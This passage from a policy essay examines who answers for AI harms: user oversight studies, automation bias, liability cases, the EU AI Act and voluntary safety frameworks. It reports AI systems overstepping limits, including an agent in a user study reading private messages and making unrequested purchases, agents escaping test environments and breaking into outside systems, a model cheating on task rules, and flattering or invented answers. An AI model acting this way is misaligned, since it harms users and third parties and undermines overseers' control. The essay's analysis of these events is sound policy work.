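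Yan's experiment is more encouraging. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or block each action individually blocked about 60% of the excess ones. They most often allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people let through. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%, although 12 people let the agent read private messages.

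These people did much better than Anthropic's professional testers because they had only 18 requests to judge, each request described the action in plain language, and more than a third were improper. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. A more reliable agent, which rarely asks for anything improper, may therefore get less careful supervision.

Yan also let people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. A firm rule would save them from having to stay alert, but they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. As a result, this group blocked only about 40% of excess actions overall. Some of its members joined later and weren't randomly assigned. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a person's sense of control is a poor guide to how much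 they have.

Developers can act on this evidence by asking users to approve fewer, more important decisions. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The company has moved most routine checking from users to its own software, which also makes it harder to blame a user for what the software misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is reasonable only if those reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention.

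### Acting together

One person who stops using ChatGPT makes no difference to OpenAI, which had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025. Larger groups have had some effect, though rarely on safety alone.

User reports have led to quick fixes when a fault was easy to see. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused ChatGPT to flatter people and praise bad ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

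Users don't always push for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for flattery. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 that August, many people protested at losing a model they found warmer, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

The clearest case of mass switching followed OpenAI's Pentagon deal in February 2026. Campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling it nearly quadrupled in a day, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days, OpenAI added clearer wording against surveillance of Americans to the contract, but it kept the deal. Its employees were protesting too, so customers weren't the only source of pressure. Switching is also easier for someone who only chats with an AI than for a hospital that has connected one to its patient records.

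The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that had attracted national press coverage. He found that roughly a quarter won some concession, and that they worked mainly by threatening companies' reputations rather than their sales. Boycotts therefore depend on press coverage, which a contract with the Pentagon attracts but a chatbot's error rate on drug interactions probably doesn't.

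Organisations that buy AI can do more to prevent harm by setting conditions for suppliers. SURF, which buys technology on behalf of Dutch universities, advised its members in December 2024 not to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant because of privacy risks. Microsoft made changes, and in 2025 SURF lowered its assessment of the risks but still urged caution. A single university would have had much less influence and might not have been able to pay for the assessment. Hospitals could jointly require suppliers to report error rates for patients like theirs and to give notice before changing a model.

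Buying power helps safety only when the buyer wants it. A powerful buyer can instead demand fewer safeguards, as the US Department of Defense did when it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses.

### Blaming the nearest person

Asking users to prevent harm makes it easier to blame them when they fail. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when people blame them for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its maker.

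One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, had minutes to understand why. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

A later case fits her description even better. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had cut the staff in each car from two people to one and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software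 was driving.

Some operators can prevent harm, and excusing them all would make everyone less safe. Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was employed to watch the road. Courts have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented, which a lawyer can check in minutes. Under Elish's argument, operators can still be held responsible, depending on what they knew and could have changed, but the same test applies to whoever designed the job. Vasquez should have been watching the road, but Uber also chose to depend on one person staying attentive through a boring task.

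*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an organisation should be able to trace a system's behaviour to somebody who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is responsible on paper but can't change the system fails this test, as does a user who approves "python3 setup.py" with no way to see what the file will do.

### Passing public duties down

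In "The Age of Responsibilization" (2008), the sociologist Ronen Shamir argued more broadly that public authorities increasingly expect others to take on moral responsibility for social problems, as if good conduct in the market could replace rules. Critics have since used "responsibilization" widely for policies that make individuals manage risks that governments used to handle. A government does this if it teaches people to spot fake videos but places no duties on the companies whose tools make them.

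Shamir was mainly writing about corporate social responsibility, so his criticism also applies to AI companies that take on public duties through voluntary pledges. Individuals have more reason to complain than companies do, because they have less power and didn't volunteer. The burden is also heaviest for people with the least time and knowledge. Someone who asked a chatbot for medical advice because they couldn't afford a doctor has nobody to check the answer with, while a wealthy patient can pay for a second opinion.

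Supporters of user responsibility can answer that companies and users can both have duties. US rules had required seat belts in new cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one, despite years of advice. Use rose steeply after states began making it compulsory in 1984. Drivers' actions mattered, so regulating only the manufacturers would have been a mistake. But most drivers changed their behaviour only when the law required it, and they relied on manufacturers to fit belts that worked.

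Much of the advice to AI users asks them to use safeguards that nobody has provided. It is fair to expect users to refuse an agent access to their bank account if it doesn't need it, but not to find the error in a confidently worded answer when they asked because they didn't understand the subject.

### The oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applications. It divides the work between the company that builds a system and the organisation that deploys it.

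The builder has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person can take part in every decision without providing real oversight, for example by approving whatever the system recommends.

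Deployers must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the July 2026 amendment kept these duties, but they won't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas. The amendment did weaken a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

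People can do some of what Article 14 expects of them. They can stop a system if it has a working switch, though a typed instruction to an agent may not be one, and they can override it if their employer lets them. Staying alert to automation bias is much harder. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on judging AI output and still followed bad advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites another experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

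Oversight can still prevent some errors, however. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors whose first answer was right kept it about 65% of the time after receiving wrong advice. Better design can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice, which contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and a traffic light showing how reliable three other AI models rated each answer. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors'. The improvement came from the display, which a hospital or its supplier can provide but an individual doctor can't. The display also relied on other AI models, which might make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

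Suppose a bank's system wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 loan applicants, and a trained employee with full authority to overturn its decisions reviews every rejection. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected bad advice 20% of the time without pay or feedback, and 42% of the time with both. If the employee overturned mistakes at the lower rate, 40 people would still lose a loan they should have had. At the higher rate, 29 would, though her training and authority would be the same.

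The Act doesn't specify how many of a system's mistakes an overseer must catch, or how long she must have for each file. A bank could test its staff by mixing applications with known answers into their ordinary work, as airports add images of fake weapons to bag scans to keep screeners alert. Telling staff afterwards which errors they missed would give them the feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need. If they still missed most of the errors, the bank would have until December 2027 to find out whether it needs a more accurate system or fewer files per person.

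## Do the courts already make developers and users answer for harm?

An applicant whom the bank's system wrongly rejects can go to court before December 2027. Most countries let people claim compensation for careless conduct and defective products, and those rules apply to AI even though few mention it. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks these rules can already deal with most harm from AI. So far, the cases support that view better for small, visible mistakes than for large ones.

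### Reasonable precautions and defective products

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. Under product liability law in most American states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the company was careful. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. In disputes over design, courts often ask whether a safer version was feasible, so they consider much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

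Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of a reasonable precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while nobody was aboard. Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone aboard if that cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Suppose a flaw in an AI assistant gives each of its 1,000,000 users a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50,000. About ten people will lose that much, so the expected harm is $500,000. The developer could fix the flaw for $200,000, or each user could spend $2 worth of time checking the assistant's work. Some users have connected the assistant to a bank account, which raises their risk to 1 in 1,000.

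| Who could act | Cost of the precaution | Expected harm it prevents | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary user | $2 | $0.50 | No |
| User who connects a bank account | $2 | $50 | Yes |

If all one million users made the check, they would spend $2 million to prevent $500,000 of losses. The developer's duty also grows with the harm it can foresee. It wouldn't have to make a fix that cost $600,000, but if it knew that 5,000 users had connected bank accounts, the expected harm would be nearly $750,000 and it would have to make the fix.

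The careless user in the last row has mostly risked her own money. In most American states, a court would reduce her compensation because of her carelessness rather than deny it.

Hand's formula is a guide, and judges usually just tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done. The formula also addresses only whether someone was careless. The claimant still has to prove that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

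### The chatbot cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. She let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claim concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed.

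The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Such a filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and any family with an open claim has to wait to be paid alongside the other creditors.

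The leading case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, including a rule that minors need a parent's consent.

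That defence places the responsibility for taking care on a distressed teenager. It looks weak by Hand's reasoning, since OpenAI could change the product for every such user at once and he was badly placed to protect himself. But the formula doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has decided that. A judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases in February 2026. More cases are still being added, and *Raine* has not reached trial.

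A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Her case has an added difficulty because the user committed a crime against other people. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the conversations did reveal a plan, a court would have to decide whether a developer that can scan millions of chats "knows" what is in them.

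### The airline and the lawyers

Deployers have weaker grounds for denying responsibility. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. When the airline refused the discount, he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

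The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. The case is over, but the decision doesn't bind other courts. The case was also unusually easy to prove, because Moffatt had a screenshot and the correct policy was on the same website.

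Courts have been strictest with lawyers who file citations that an AI system invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving such material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database counts cases rather than sanctions, and many involve people without a lawyer. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

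Penalties for lawyers who file false AI citations vary widely. A New York federal judge ended a case because of one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault for one brief but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

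Another court had to choose between penalizing a lawyer and penalizing his firm. When the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the court made him pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Hand would have divided responsibility in roughly the same way, because the firm had taken its precautions and the remaining one, reading the cases, would have taken the lawyer very little effort.

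It is less clear that punishment has made lawyers careful. Courts have fined them for this since 2023, yet the number of cases kept rising for years. It has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, though courts and researchers may still find more cases from those months. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, developers did more to reduce these cases by improving their products than judges did by telling users to check.

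### Agents that act on their own

Nobody yet knows who pays when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers without being told to. The first lawsuits over the incidents of summer 2026 are only a few weeks old.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and that Iowa added a separate count about its testing of autonomous agents. In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July, and that the company took days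 to notice. The groups want court orders, so even a complete victory wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

Negligence is probably the best claim for a victim of such a break-in. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, and the developers say they didn't intend any of this. A negligence claimant needs to show only that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet. But the law may not compensate a victim whose only loss was the cost of investigating.

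### Europe's new directive and the one it dropped

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the EU's product liability law to treat software as a product. Anyone who develops a defective AI system, or sells one under their own name, must compensate the people it injures, whether or not they were careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under rules from 1985.

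Several of the directive's rules address the difficulty of proving that an AI system was defective or caused an injury. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions. It can't escape liability through its terms of service or by blaming a third party who contributed to the harm, but a court may reduce the compensation of a claimant who was careless.

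If the mother who took a painkiller with her blood thinner lived in the EU, she could use these rules to claim against the pharmacy that put its name on the chatbot. She could probably also claim against the developer if its model was a defective component, and either would owe her the full amount of her damages.

Most of the other victims would get nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the user whose assistant loses $50,000, the rejected loan applicant or Moffatt. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. A company also avoids liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover harm by an agent that escapes during internal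 testing. Nor is a company liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for models whose workings even their developers don't understand.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these people. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The rejected applicant could have used both provisions against the bank.

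The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and did so that October. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris AI summit. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble.

The agent break-ins reopened the argument over liability, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, which would close one of the gaps. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act mostly sets requirements for companies and lets officials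 fine them. Fines go to public funds, so a person who was hurt still needs a liability rule to get compensation.

### Proof, contracts and time

Even a good liability rule fails if nobody can prove what caused the harm. Suppose that ten users in a million would have lost $50,000 each to ordinary fraud anyway, and that a flaw in their AI assistant adds five more. For each of the fifteen victims, the chance that the flaw caused the loss is one in three. Civil courts generally require proof that it more likely than not did, so all fifteen could lose their cases and the developer would pay nothing for $250,000 of harm. Many victims won't even get to court. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision.

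Unlike most products, chatbots leave a written record. In April 2026 a woman who said her former partner was using ChatGPT to stalk her sued OpenAI, and within days a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Such logs can show what the system told a user, but not what the user would have done without it.

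Contracts can also leave harm uncompensated. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses their AI agents cause. Developers' terms typically limit what they will pay a hospital or pharmacy, which can then owe a patient far more than it can recover from the developer when a model fails. Such terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, and American courts are often reluctant to enforce them against an injured consumer. They work best against business customers, who had a lawyer and could have bargained, although a small clinic probably couldn't have bargained for much.

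Courts, like regulators, move more slowly than the technology. The *Raine* case was five months old when the court grouped it with the others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The judge approved the team of lawyers who would lead the claims another six months later (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so any jury verdict on its design will come several models late.

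Defenders of liability reply that it works mainly because companies fear a verdict long before one is reached. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it meant to improve on the day the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while it was facing lawsuits from several families. Journalists and politicians were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure. In both cases, though, the company took these steps after a child had died.

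### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

The threat of a verdict also deters a developer only up to a point, because the developer can't lose more than it owns, and insurers are wary of covering the rest. In the worst cases, there might be no working court to sue in.

"Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while the company still exists and has money.

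Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay only $100 billion of it. The unpaid $900 billion, multiplied by 1 in 10,000, is $90 million of expected harm that the developer can ignore. If the release will probably also cause ten smaller accidents of the same kind, a court following Weil's approach would add $9 million to the damages in each.

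The Medicare breach in Australia is the sort of case Weil has in mind. Its direct effects were minor, so ordinary damages would be small and would do little to deter OpenAI. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider how likely the same failure was to have caused terrible harm.

But nobody knows how likely the disaster was. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance at one in a million, the extra payment in the example would fall from $9 million to $90,000. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. Judges or legislators would have to change those rules before the scheme could work. It would also collect nothing if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

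Weil also argues for strict liability for harm from the most dangerous AI activities, so that victims wouldn't have to identify the precaution a developer missed. That would help when nobody knows what a reasonable precaution is, as is often the case with frontier models. It would also make developers pay for accidents that no amount of care could have prevented. Weil considers that fair because the developers chose to run the risk. Facing that liability, some developers would presumably build less.

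### When a promise becomes evidence

When courts don't know what reasonable care requires, they usually start with industry practice. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run will struggle to justify skipping it. The voluntary standards and safety frameworks that companies have written since 2023 could therefore acquire some legal force without legislation.

A low industry standard isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Hand still held the owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. If every AI developer rushed, a court could still find them all negligent.

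Someone harmed by a Grok 4.7 agent that broke the rules of its task could cite Gray Swan's test results, in which OpenAI's best model cheated far less often, as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The comparison would count for less in Europe, since under the new directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general accuse OpenAI in their complaints of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. If they win, a company that breaks a safety pledge could have to pay under ordinary consumer-protection law for making a false statement to its customers, even if no AI law enforces the pledge.

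California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This limits how far they can cut back on promises and written records, as a cautious lawyer might advise developers to do.

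## Do voluntary measures delay law or prepare it?

Anthropic voluntarily published the first AI safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. Two years after Anthropic's, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one. Some people conclude that voluntary measures prepare law, because companies try a practice, outsiders see whether it works, and legislators then require it of everyone.

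Others think voluntary measures delay law, because voters and legislators stop pressing for a statute once companies seem to be dealing with the problem. The companies remain free to drop the measures later. Both effects could happen together, since a company's framework might make a modest law easier to pass and a strict one harder.

### Doing just enough

In "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how companies could deliberately hold off a law. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a rule. Companies that anticipate this restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

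Suppose a statute would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign to get it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the public gains a net 6 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 6, a statute would add only 4, which is what the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign and the companies avoid having to provide the remaining 4.

The public is no worse off in this example, since it ends up with 6 either way. Maxwell and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, self-regulation of this kind leaves everyone at least as well off once the cost of the political fight is included. They also found that companies cut toxic releases faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation, though it doesn't show that the cuts kept any law from passing.

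The model's reassuring result depends on the public knowing what a voluntary measure is worth. If a measure seems to be worth 6 but is worth 2, nobody campaigns and the public gets only 2. This is a realistic worry with AI because companies don't have to publish what their auditors find, and METR's review showed that even a detailed risk report can understate a risk.

The result also depends on how much a campaign costs. If it cost 7 instead of 4, companies would need to provide only 3. Campaigning for AI safety is probably expensive, because the subject is technical and the people at risk are scattered. A frightening incident makes it cheaper, because reporters and legislators are already interested, so companies have to provide more. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. AI models broke into outside systems over the summer, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. But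 the companies might have signed simply because they were alarmed by what their models had done.

### Experiments on support for regulation

In "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested one step of this process, the point at which people stop asking for a law. They ran experiments with three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how support for strict government regulation changed. Fairly modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry joined.

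The programmes also influenced activists and officials, which is worrying because one might expect them to be harder to satisfy than voters. Given the finding about whole industries, the White House accord should have done less to reduce demand for a law because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it.

"Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax" (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they were also offered a milder measure, which would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Hagmann and colleagues think the milder measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much expense. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the milder measure would achieve, and people still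 supported the milder measure.

The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues apply better to AI because they concerned promises by companies, whereas the green electricity scheme was a government policy. Both teams measured opinions about a familiar problem soon after people had read a short description, so neither could show whether a bill would fail months later. People also know less about AI evaluations than about pollution, which might make them easier to reassure. But Americans heard about the accord just after hearing that the signatories' models had hacked other organisations.

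*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, has people compare proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Some proposals rely on government authorities and others on self-regulation by technology firms. The results can show which proposals people prefer, but not whether an existing promise from firms makes people less interested in a law.

The result about disclosure is the most useful for companies that want to avoid delaying law. A developer that calls its audit a stopgap and states what the audit can't do should weaken the case for a statute less than one that presents the audit as a solution. The accord's text is closer to the first approach. According to Rugaber and colleagues, it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump presented it differently, telling reporters that he was seeing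 "tremendous self-policing".

### How company frameworks became law

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 spread safety frameworks beyond the first three developers. Within nineteen months, the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules based on these frameworks.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Write a safety framework, follow it, and send it and a report on each model to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
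| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Dates | Published July 2025; the AI Act's duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

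The duties to have a framework apply only to the largest developers or the most advanced models. In California and New York, they cover a developer only if it has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and has annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The EU's code is still voluntary, but it covers duties that the AI Act makes binding. A company that signs has an accepted way to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must persuade the AI Office by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter goes further than the state laws by requiring outside evaluations of many models. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

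This history is good evidence that voluntary measures prepare the way for law. A legislator who wanted to require safety frameworks in 2025 could read a dozen existing ones, see what companies had left out, and answer anyone who claimed it couldn't be done. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that it is crucial to show a practice works voluntarily before a government makes it compulsory, because otherwise the rule might prove unworkable or do harm.

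Wildeford compares AI to aviation, where safety practices that airlines adopted through industry associations later became the basis of federal rules. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out that American aviation companies also pressed for federal regulation because they thought the public wouldn't fly without it. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

Wildeford also sees two problems with relying on the same process for AI. AI may not have the decades that aviation had to develop its standards. Aviation regulators could also learn from crashes, and Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody in a position to respond.

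The laws that were enacted also stayed close to what companies were already doing. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments agreed with the governor cut both limits by 90%.

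CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing the most powerful models. By 2026, the emerging consensus favored having companies publish frameworks. Company practice had prepared the law, but it may also have limited how far legislators went.

SB 53 still constrains developers by making a framework compulsory. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can also be fined for breaking the version in force. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with $10 billion in revenue, equivalent to $10 for someone who earns $100,000 a year.

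### Congress on the day of the accord

Congress was already working on AI bills when companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, so the weeks around that date are a rough test of whether the accord delayed legislation.

On 10 September, senators from both parties seemed close to introducing a safety bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan, it would have let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge that decision in court.

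Six days later, the chance of passing anything before the November elections was almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the full House by 17 September.

The Senate talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the two parties hadn't agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported this at 4:43 a.m., hours before Trump announced the accord, so the signing can't have caused the stall. Senators might have known that an accord was coming, but there were other obstacles. Roll Call's *AI threats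 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites Trump's opposition to regulation as one.

That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his bill to make safety reviews mandatory. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that the Senate then left Washington and that Warner didn't expect it back until after the election. Bills on disputed subjects rarely pass by unanimous consent, so Warner's would probably have failed even without an accord. Cruz also had his own reason to object, because he was negotiating a different bill.

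House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence that voluntary measures delay law. Johnson, who has much control over which bills the House votes on, stood with Trump and the executives at the White House and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord gave him something to point to instead of a bill. But the House had already let 11 bills wait before the accord, so he may not have needed an excuse.

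### Three stronger bills

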